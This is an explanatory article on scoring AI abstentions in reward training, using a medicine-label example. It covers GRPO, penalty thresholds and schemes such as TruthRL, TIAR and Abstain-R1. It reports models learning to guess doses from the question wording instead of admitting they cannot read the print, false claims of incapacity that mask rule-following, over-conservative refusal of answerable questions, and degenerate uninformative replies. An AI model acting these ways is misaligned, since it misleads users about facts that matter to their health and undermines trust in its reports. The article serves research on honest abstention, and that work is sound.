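# How reward schemes should score answers of the form "I cannot perceive that"

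## What "I cannot perceive that" can mean, and how a reward shapes it

Large language models answer questions by generating text. Many now also accept images, and these are called vision-language models. Developers shape the answers of both kinds by having a grader score them. The grader may be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

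Answers that withhold what the user asked for are awkward to score. Researchers call this abstention, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as the refusal to answer a query. A model may abstain because it lacks a fact, because its input lacks the evidence, or because it cannot make out something that is there. Researchers disagree about whether training should score these refusals alike.

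### One medicine label, five refusals

When a user asks a model about the dose printed on a medicine label and the model declines to answer, at least five things may have gone wrong.

| What happened | What would remedy it | Kind of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The label is legible, but the user wants to know whether the dose exceeds the usual maximum, and the model lacks that figure | A lookup | Knowledge |
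| The user attached no photo | A photo | Missing evidence |
| The photo is too blurred for anyone to read | A better photo | Missing evidence |
| A person could read the print, but it is too small for the model's image encoder | A better encoder, or a tool that crops and enlarges | Incapacity |
| The model accepts only text | A model that takes images, or a tool that turns print into text | Incapacity |

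The image encoder in a vision-language model converts pixels into the numbers the other parts of the model work on, so those parts never receive any detail the encoder drops.

These refusals can mostly be told apart by what would fix them. In a knowledge refusal, the model lacks a fact that a lookup could supply. In a missing-evidence refusal, the input is absent or does not contain the answer, so no observer could give it. In an incapacity refusal, the model cannot perceive or represent something that a more capable observer could. Remedies can overlap, since a close-up would fix small print as well as blur. Small print is still a case of incapacity, because somebody else could read the dose from the same photo.

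The boundaries are harder to draw from the model's side. A text-only model may receive exactly the same input whether or not the user tried to send a photo. When an encoder blurs small print, the result may closely resemble, further inside the model, a label that was out of focus in the photo. So the ground of a refusal, meaning the actual reason an answer is unavailable, can differ from the stated reason. A user who is wrongly told "your photo is blurred" will take the same photo again, perhaps several times.

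Existing classifications sometimes merge these cases. Wen and colleagues sort the causes of abstention under three headings: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The missing and blurred photos belong under the query, which includes insufficient context. The heading for model knowledge covers the model's capabilities in general, including its design and training, so the missing fact and the small print both belong there. Their formal scheme also merges these two cases. It scores each query from 0 to 1 on answerability, the model's confidence in its response and agreement with human values, and the system abstains fully if any score is zero. A confidence score of zero is enough reason to abstain on the dose, but it does not show whether a lookup or a better encoder would help.

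### Reading tokens instead of letters

The small print is a case of representational incapacity, in which the model receives input in a form that hides or omits what the user asks about. Researchers have measured the same problem more closely in text, where the form of the input hides spelling.

Most language models do not receive letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks of characters learned from how often they occur, and passes the model a number for each one. The cuts vary by model. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compares tokenizers on "antidisestablishmentarianism", which is nine tokens for Anthropic's Claude and five for Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. A token's number does not encode which letters the token contains. The best-known symptom is trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), large language models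 could not do this until recently.

A model of this kind still encodes some information about spelling. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. It used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what those activations encode. Each word was placed in a sentence that asked nothing about it, and the probes were run on the word's own tokens. In all 16 models, the probes recovered the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter better than a baseline that used only crude properties of the word, such as its length. About 70% of that signal was already in the token embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before the model processes it further. The probes could not recover word length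 from the word's tokens, only from the position where the model was about to answer a question about it.

So the letters are partly available to the model, and accuracy falls gradually as words are split into more tokens. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on deterministic string tasks. When the models were asked for the number of characters in an English word, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, accuracy was 97.7% on single-token words and 46.2% on words split into six or more tokens. With reasoning on, the figures were 100% and 75%. One model, Gemma4-31B, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared". Random strings of letters were easier than English words. Tokenizers split them more finely, at about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English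 words, so less of the spelling is hidden inside each token.

Some evidence counts against attributing all of this to tokens. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a spelling task in which, within one family of models, the number of tokens had no predictive value beyond word length. On that account, long words are hard because they have more characters to keep track of. But length cannot explain why random strings were easier, since Larni and colleagues matched them to the English words in length. Tokens and length probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the task, so "I cannot see letters" is an unreliable explanation for any particular mistake.

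Stronger models mostly overcome the problem. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on five letter-counting questions, asking each question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it set high. Pooled accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with it. When asked to count the w's in "waspbewwy", a made-up word that it cannot have memorised, GPT-5.4 was right 0 times out of 100 without reasoning and 100 times with it. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. They spelled the words out in their visible replies even when reasoning was off, which seems to fully explain their success, since a letter written separately is no longer hidden in a chunk. All three companies have since released newer models. *From Early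 Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random answers when counting letters. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave one fixed answer, typically "1", whatever the word.

A better encoder works too. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares matched models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters that read either tokens or bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per letter in ordinary English). On CUTE, a test of manipulating words and letters, the byte models scored between 99.2% and 99.9%, and the token models between 69.9% and 80.8%. However, reading bytes makes the input much longer, and the token models still predicted text better for the same amount of training computation. In vision-language models built on both kinds, the byte versions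 were also better at reading text in images, scoring 42.4% against 34.7% on the OCRBench test at the largest size. So when a model fails to read the small print on a medicine label, the problem may lie in the encoder, or partly in the language model behind it.

Now suppose GPT-5.4, asked about "waspbewwy", had replied that it reads tokens and therefore cannot count letters. It does read tokens, but it can count the letters with enough effort, so this would be a false incapacity claim, which means saying "I cannot perceive that" about something the model can perceive. Other claims of this form would be fair. Larni and colleagues also asked for the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and no model given four worked examples scored above 6.75%. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of keeping a running count over a long stretch, which is closer to a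 failure of computation than of perception, and they recommend using ordinary code for such tasks. Judging whether an incapacity claim is true therefore requires knowing what the particular model can do with the particular item, at the given level of effort and with the available tools, not just what kind of input it reads.

### The MM-SAP quadrant

*MM-SAP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to draw these distinctions for images. It starts from four quadrants, defined by whether the model has a piece of information and whether it is aware of having or lacking it. If the model can read "50 mg" on the medicine label and says so, the dose is a known known. If it cannot supply the dose and declines to answer, the dose is a known unknown. If it could have read the dose but declines to give it, the dose is an unknown known. The dangerous case is the unknown unknown, where the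 model lacks the dose but gives one anyway.

To decide what counts as known, they divide what one can ask about an image into three types, with a set of multiple-choice questions for each. Basic visual information, such as colour or the presence of an object, has 400 questions. Knowledge-intensive visual information, such as recognising a landmark or a brand, has 350. Information beyond the image has another 400, and this set includes details that are blurred or hidden. Every question offers a refusal among its options, and the type of question determines what a refusal is worth:

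- For information beyond the image, refusing is the only correct choice.
- For basic visual information, refusing earns nothing, because the scheme assumes that every model has learned these concepts.
- For knowledge-intensive questions a refusal counts only if it survives a check. The test removes the refusal option and makes the model choose again, and if it now picks the right answer, the refusal was a mistake.

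The check is well designed because it judges the basis for a refusal by how the model responds when it has to answer, and ignores the reason the model gives. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision model, declined more knowledge-intensive questions than most competing models, and the check showed that it knew the answer in about 26% of those refusals. When questions required information beyond the image, GPT-4V correctly refused 77% of the time, while no open-source model reached 40%. These models are old, and the figures are now only of historical interest.

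Even with newer models, the scheme gives a model that truthfully says it cannot read the dose in small print the same score as one that invents a dose. A person can see the dose, and reading it needs no outside knowledge, so the scheme classes it as basic visual information and treats it as known to the model. The same answer about the blurred label, which is only a few pixels worse, would earn full marks. The assumption that models can perceive all basic visual information looks doubtful even on the test's own results. GPT-4V correctly answered 66.9% of the basic questions it chose to answer, and the best model in the comparison reached 76.6%. Some of the errors must involve things the models could not make out, but we can't tell how many because the forced second choice covered only the knowledge-intensive questions. The scheme also has no place for the text-only model, since every model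 it tests can take an image.

### Refusals on grounds of safety

A model might also be able to read the label but decline to give the dose because its developer does not want it to discuss medication. No lookup, photo or encoder would change that, only a different rule. Wen and colleagues classify such refusals under human values, and *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates "should not" refusals from "cannot" refusals. The dispute over how to reward "I cannot perceive that" concerns "cannot" refusals. A model that says it cannot see the label when it is really following a rule has made a false incapacity claim.

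Different reasons for abstaining can overlap inside a model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied abstention over ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests in two small open models. For each cause, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the phrase that gave a reason to abstain, such as a real novel in one and an invented novel in the other. They averaged the model's activations over 64 questions of each type and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Adding that direction to the activations in the middle layers made abstention more frequent, and subtracting it made abstention rarer. Directions from one cause also shifted abstention for the other causes, so the three share a component. None of the questions concerned perception, and the experiment steered finished models without training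 any, but the results suggest a risk that rewarding one sort of refusal may make the others more common.

### How a score changes what a model does

Training after the initial stage of text prediction uses a few different methods, and a refusal enters each of them differently.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with written model answers, and training adjusts the model to make each token of the written answer more probable given the prompt. There is no score as such, only an example to imitate. To teach abstention this way, one method in Wen and colleagues' survey replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trains on the result. This works, but the survey also cites studies in which models trained this way became too conservative and refused questions they could have answered. Examples that state an incapacity can also go out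 of date. "You did not attach a photo" is a correct reply for any model that receives that prompt, but "The print is too small for me to read" can be correct for one encoder and false for its successor, even though the photo is the same.

Preference training works on comparisons. A judge sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one, and a collection of such marked pairs is preference data. Developers commonly use it to train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is by giving it a number. In the usual formulation the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

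$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's numbers for the two answers. If it gives "I can't read the print" a 2 and an invented "500 mg" a 0, it predicts that a judge will prefer the refusal about 88% of the time. Training moves the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded choices, and the reward model can then grade new answers by the million. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. Either way the model inherits the judges' habits. If judges tend to prefer a confident dose to an admission that the print is illegible, perhaps because they did not check the label, the refusal gets the low number.

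In *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2025) built preference data that ranks a right answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, for each of roughly 200,000 questions about image properties such as blur, noise and lighting. They made the wrong answer by masking part of the right one and having a model fill the gap without seeing the image, and the middle answer by writing "I don't know" in the gap. This teaches a model that admitting ignorance is better than inventing an answer, but it cannot teach the model to distinguish between reasons for not knowing, since the middle answer always has the same words in the gap.

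Reinforcement learning does away with ready-made answers. The model writes its own, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that did well. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a version of this that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the average of its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

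Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion to its size.

Take the label with the small print, and say the true dose is 50 mg. The grader uses a ternary reward, here +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model produces four answers:

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
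|---|---|---|---|
| "5 mg" | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "500 mg" | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "The photo is too blurred to read" | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| "The print is too small for me to make out" | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |

The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Both invented doses become less likely and both refusals more likely, even though a refusal's reward is 0, because 0 is above the average.

If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, all four answers score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If one of the guesses happens to be the correct "50 mg", the average rises to 0.25. That guess then scores 0.75 above the average, while both refusals score 0.25 below it, the same as the remaining wrong dose. Repeated over many labels, this trains the model to guess.

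With the same ternary reward but a label the model can read, the group might be three answers of "50 mg" and one refusal. The average is now 0.75, so the refusal falls 0.75 below it and becomes less likely. GRPO therefore treats a refusal differently depending on whether the model could have answered, even if nobody records why it refused. This is a reason to leave the ground for refusing out of the score. But GRPO compares a refusal only with the other answers in its group. When the user attached no photo, guesses fail just as they do on the small print, so a refusal gains just as much. And on the small print, "the photo is too blurred" gains exactly as much as "the print is too small for me", though the first is false and leads the user to take another picture.

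Much of the testing has the same limit. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about video, notes that earlier work, mostly on images, scores abstention only by whether the model declines. A developer could also score accurate refusals higher than inaccurate ones, or score refusals for incapacity, where a better model would have answered, lower than refusals for missing evidence. Both schemes require a grader that can determine the reason for a refusal, and both give the model something new to aim at, including how it words an excuse.

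## The view that all abstentions should earn the same score

The simplest alternative to scoring abstentions by their reasons is to give them all the same score. The grader then needs to know only whether an answer was right and how much harm a wrong answer does.

The case for this view goes beyond convenience. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving the right dose from a photo of a medicine label, and a wrong dose is dangerous. The model should decline whether the print is too small for its encoder or the photo is out of focus, because a user who acted on a wrong dose would suffer the same harm in either case. The reason for declining may affect what the user does next, but not whether declining was right. A single score also avoids rewarding the model for giving one reason rather than another.

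### When answering is worth the risk

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right. The grader gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is the penalty for an error. The expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays only when this expression is above zero, which means

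$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The formula does not include the reason for abstaining. Small print, blur and missing knowledge affect the decision only by lowering $p$.

With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 1/2, and with $\lambda = 3$ it is 3/4. Suppose the model's best reading of the label is "50 mg", with a 60% chance of being right. With $\lambda = 1$, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the model should answer. With $\lambda = 3$, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should decline. If the user sends a closer photo and the chance rises to 80%, the expected score with $\lambda = 3$ becomes 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and the model should answer. With $\lambda = 0$, which is ordinary accuracy scoring, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

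Researchers use different scales for these scores, but only the position of the abstention score between the other two matters. If $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ are the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, the threshold is

$$t = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

A scheme that gives 1, 0.75 and 0 therefore has the same threshold as one that gives 1, 0 and −3.

The same threshold applies in training with GRPO. If a group contains $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers, its average reward is above zero exactly when $n_c > \lambda n_w$, or equivalently when the share of attempts that succeed is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Refusals then score below average and become less likely. If the share is below the threshold, they become more likely. This works without the model stating its confidence, although other schemes do reward stated confidence.

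### From the reject option to stated penalties

The idea is older than language models. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) trace it to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on recognizing printed characters, in which a classifier may reject an input instead of naming it. They applied this reject option to models that answer questions about images, which previously had to answer every question. One intended use of such models is to help people with visual impairments, who often cannot check the answers.

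"Reliable Visual Question Answering" measured coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the error rate on those questions. The most accurate of the four models tested, CLIP-ViL, got about 70% on VQA v2, a large set of questions about everyday photos. When it answered only if its top probability was high enough to keep risk at 1%, it covered 6.8% of the questions. The researchers then trained a selector, a small network that predicts how accurate an answer will be from the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the answer. This raised coverage to 15.6%. A perfect selector would have reached about 66%, so most of the abstentions were still unnecessary.

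Effective Reliability combines coverage and risk in one number. An answer that is at least partly right earns its accuracy, an abstention earns 0, and an entirely wrong answer earns $-c$, so $c$ plays the role of $\lambda$. With $c = 1$, CLIP-ViL scored 47.7 when it answered everything and 55.5 with the selector. With $c = 100$, it scored −2,163 when it answered everything and 8.0 with the selector, which let it answer only about 11% of the questions. The score treats a question that nobody could answer from the photo the same as one that only this model got wrong.

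Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a proposal for how the whole field should run its tests. They proved that if a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They then checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who choose between models by these scores will keep the one that guesses.

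They propose writing a confidence target and its penalty into each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above $t$, and it loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This is the threshold formula solved for the penalty, so targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 0.75 target, but its formula gives 3.) The right penalty depends on the use. Without a stated target, a cautious model will score higher than a bold one under some penalties and lower under others, so neither is better overall. Stating the target lets one model, in principle, do best at every target by adjusting how often it abstains.

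*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, tried this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under plain accuracy scoring, the method lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the method raised every score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

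This paper also shows that one can take the difference between grounds for abstaining seriously and still want a single score. It attributes some errors to facts that are absent or rare in the training data, such as an obscure person's birthday, and others to poor representation, as in letter counting. This distinction is close to the one between lacking knowledge and incapacity, but the paper applies the same scoring rule to both.

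It is less clear whether stating a penalty is enough to change a model's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, with announced penalties ranging from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 10% of the time and right otherwise averages about −9 points a question. The two studies used different models and questions, and models may be better at detecting gaps in their knowledge of obscure facts than mistakes in their reasoning. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also announces payoffs in the prompt, but it asks for the model's confidence and gives guidance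 on how the model ought to behave as well.

### Training with a single score for abstention

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that the penalty has to be part of training, and several groups have now tried this. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a ternary reward of +1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. For Llama on CRAG with documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version that gave −1 for both errors and abstentions answered more questions correctly (60.3%), but it got 39.5% wrong and almost never abstained. On hard questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5%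 of the time.

Accuracy did not improve in every setting. Without documents, Qwen's average accuracy over the four sets fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. That is an overall improvement if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, which is the assumption behind the reward.

One of their variants comes close to scoring a refusal by its ground. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was right. The variant then gave +1 instead of 0 for abstaining on marked questions. The average truthfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the marking, which was done once while the model's knowledge boundary kept moving. The variant also gave −1 for any answer to a marked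 question, even a correct one, so it punished whatever the model had since learned to answer. The result suggests caution about fixed labels for what a model can't do, which would go out of date in the same way for an image encoder that is still in training. It is weaker evidence about scoring refusals by their ground, because the marks recorded only that the model had failed and not why.

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty, $\lambda$, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B with $\lambda$ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, using 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With $\lambda = 0$ the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With moderate penalties it abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With $\lambda = 10$ it was right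 more than 99% of the time when it answered, and with $\lambda = 20$ it stopped answering. On hard problems from the MATH set, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 cut the larger Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and it abstained on about 34% of the problems.

No single model was best at every penalty. The puzzle model trained with $\lambda = 0$ scored 0.84 with no penalty for errors and −2.36 with a penalty of 20 points per error, while the one trained with $\lambda = 10$ scored 0.56 at the higher penalty. At this model size, the method worked poorly for training one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states. On MATH, that model's abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points over the range of penalties, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models.

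They also found a use for abstentions that give no reason. They put each puzzle to the most cautious model first and passed it to a bolder one whenever the model answered "I don't know". This cascade got 88.1% of the puzzles right with an average of 2.2 queries. It works because the models differ in how readily they answer. It would help less with small print, because models that share an encoder all miss the same detail, and the boldest would guess.

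Changing the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty at 1 also moves the threshold. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table adds the threshold each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
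|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 50.8% | 0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 7% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 6% | 78% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 10.3% | 41% |

Both models abstained more as the threshold rose, but Granite's abstentions rose much more abruptly. This may be because Granite was less accurate before training, when it got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5%. Under the threshold formula, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should abstain on everything once the threshold passes its average accuracy. That happens just below 0.5 for Granite, but Qwen's average was above every threshold in the table. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

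Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CRAG and got the best truthfulness score with a reward of 0 for abstaining. A reward of 0.5 lowered errors from 19.4% to 15.8%, but raised abstention from 24.0% to 33.7% and produced fewer correct answers. A negative reward led to more errors.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), abstaining earns as much as a correct answer. The grader retrieves documents from the web and gives a response 1 if nothing in it contradicts them and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. The implied threshold is 1, so answering can never score higher than abstaining. The model keeps answering because training also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. The model can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by leaving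 correct answers alone and replacing wrong ones with abstentions.

With this grader, Qwen3-8B's errors fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known entities, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, which asks hard science questions. The model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. When told to answer regardless, it was about as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten anything. But these results depend on the strength of the KL penalty, and with a weak one the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses. This grader would also be of little use for the medicine label, since documents about a drug can't show what is printed on one particular packet.

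### TIAR: a reward that follows the success rate

A fixed abstention reward gives the same score for abstaining on a question the model nearly always gets wrong as on one it gets wrong slightly more often than not. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on how hard the question is for the model. GRPO already samples several responses to each question, so *TIAR* uses them to compute $p$, the share of attempts that are correct. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, an attempt earns $2p - 1$ on average. *TIAR* sets the value of abstaining to the negative of this, $1 - 2p$, which is the expected loss the model avoids minus the expected gain it gives up.

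If the model succeeds in one attempt out of five, $p = 0.2$ and abstaining is worth +0.6; if it succeeds in four out of five, $p = 0.8$ and abstaining is worth −0.6. When $p = 0.5$ the value is 0, as in the plain ternary reward. Abstaining is still the better choice only when $p$ is below 0.5, because only then does $1 - 2p$ exceed $2p - 1$. But training pushes the model more strongly towards the better choice. At $p = 0.2$, the gap between abstaining and attempting is 0.6 under the plain reward and 1.2 under the new one.

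Putting this value directly into the reward weakens the signal for correct answers, because GRPO scores every answer against the same group average. Suppose that of eight sampled answers to a hard question, one is correct, four are wrong and three are refusals, so that $p = 0.2$. A reward of 0.6 for each refusal raises the average and so lowers the correct answer's advantage. Pan and colleagues avoid this by computing the advantages with the plain ternary reward and then adding $1 - 2p$ to those of the refusals.

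| Method | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of a refusal | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ternary reward | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 0.6 added to the reward for refusing | +1.34 | +0.87 | −0.99 |
| TIAR | +1.98 | +1.14 | −0.90 |

TIAR's measured benefit is small. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on 656 questions from CRAG and tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 question sets that includes many questions a model should decline to answer. For Llama, TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on only 17 of the 31 sets, judged by a score that counts both missed and unnecessary refusals, and each result comes from a single training run. None of the benchmark's six categories concerns perception. Like the fixed rewards, TIAR does not take into account the reason for a refusal.

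### Right without seeing

All these schemes depend on the chance of being right, and a model can have a good chance of being right about a picture without getting any information from it. Suppose the user names the medicine in the question, and four out of five packets of that medicine say 50 mg. A model that can't read the print can answer "50 mg" from the wording of the question alone and be right 80% of the time. With $\lambda = 3$, its expected score is +0.2, against 0 for truthfully saying that it can't read the label. Over many labels, this difference trains the model to answer instead of admitting that it can't read them.

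The reward does not distinguish this model from one that can read. Under GRPO, a refusal scores below correct answers by the same amount whether the model read them from the print or guessed them from the question. TIAR would subtract a further 0.6 from the refusal whenever the guess is right four times out of five. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used would probably not detect the guess either, because two guesses from the same wording will usually agree.

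The problem is much more serious for perception than for the other grounds. When a user asks for a fact, they want the model to use its background knowledge. When there is no photo, a sensible grader marks any claim about what the label says as wrong, so every guess incurs the penalty $\lambda$. When the print is in the photo but the model can't resolve it, the grader has the true dose, and a blind guess can match it.

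Whitehead and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how well a question's wording predicts when a model should answer. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a version of their selector trained on only the question scored 51.8, compared with 55.1 for the full version. With a penalty of 10 the scores were 10.3 and 24.7, and with a penalty of 100 they were 0.9 and 7.3. So when the penalty is low, the question alone is nearly enough to decide when to answer. These experiments do not measure blind answering, which researchers test by removing the images, because the model that produced the answers did receive the image.

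It also suggests raising the penalty as a partial remedy. With $\lambda = 9$, the threshold is 0.9 and the 80% guess has an expected score of −1. But the same penalty discourages answers from a model that actually reads the print and gets it right 85% of the time, and it doesn't deter guesses that are right 95% of the time.

Defenders of the single score can reply that a correct answer is useful however the model arrived at it. A pharmacist who can't fully read a smudged label will also use what they know about the drug. If the 80% figure is accurate and the penalty matches the harm a mistake would do, users are on average better off with the guess than with a refusal. This seems right when the user wants a best estimate and any estimate would tell them something they didn't know.

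This view fails when the user wants to know about a particular packet. Imagine 100 packets, of which 80 are labelled 50 mg and 20 are labelled 100 mg. One model can't see the print and always answers "50 mg". Another reads the print badly and is right 80% of the time on both kinds. Both get 80 right and 20 wrong, so they earn the same total under any penalty. But the first model is wrong about all 20 of the stronger packets, while the second is right about 16 of them. Someone who photographs a label is often checking for such an exception, and the first model would give the same answer for any photo. If the user already expected 50 mg, that answer makes them more certain without telling them anything new.

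The reply also depends on the 80% figure holding beyond the packets in the training set. If the manufacturer changes the standard dose, a model that guesses from the wording instead of reading the print will keep reporting the old one. A developer can defend against both problems by balancing the training set so that each wording appears equally often with each dose. The blind guess is then right only half the time, which is below the threshold for $\lambda = 3$. This keeps the single score, but it works only for patterns the developer thinks to check.

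"I can't read the print, but this medicine usually comes as 50 mg" is a better response than either the guess or the refusal, because the user gets the estimate and knows not to treat it as a reading. Kalai and colleagues concede in both papers that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining is too crude for such hedged answers. A grader limited to those categories has to score this response no higher than a bare "50 mg" if it counts as correct, or no higher than "I don't know" if it counts as an abstention.

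## The view that a refusal must name what is missing

"I can't tell you the dose" leaves the user to work out whether to take a sharper photo, move the camera closer or ask a pharmacist. The main argument for scoring a stated reason is that the user can learn from it which of these to do. A user who acts on a wrong reason wastes an attempt, so a wrong reason should score lower than a right one.

A correct reason is also some evidence that the model recognised the gap. A model can learn to refuse a fixed share of label photos without looking at them, and some of those labels will happen to be unreadable. If the grader also scores the reason, this model has to guess it, and with three equally common reasons it will be right a third of the time. A model that recognised the gap might be right nine times in ten. A correct reason would then multiply the odds that the model recognised the gap by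 0.9 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.7. That is modest evidence, but a more detailed reason is stronger evidence, because a blind guesser would rarely come up with "I can read the brand name, but the line with the dose is smeared".

### The Abstain-R1 reward

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) built a reward of this kind for text questions. They use questions that are clear but can't be answered from the information given, for instance because a condition is missing or the premises contradict each other. One example gives an equation for $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$ but never defines $y$. A good refusal points out that $y$ is undefined, while a poor one asks for something that wouldn't help.

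They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on about 4,600 written examples. They then trained it with GRPO on a set of paired questions, mostly mathematical, of which about 30% were unanswerable. The reward depends on which sort of question it is:

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
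| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

A correctly formatted response earns 1 more, which cancels out when every response in the group has the right format.

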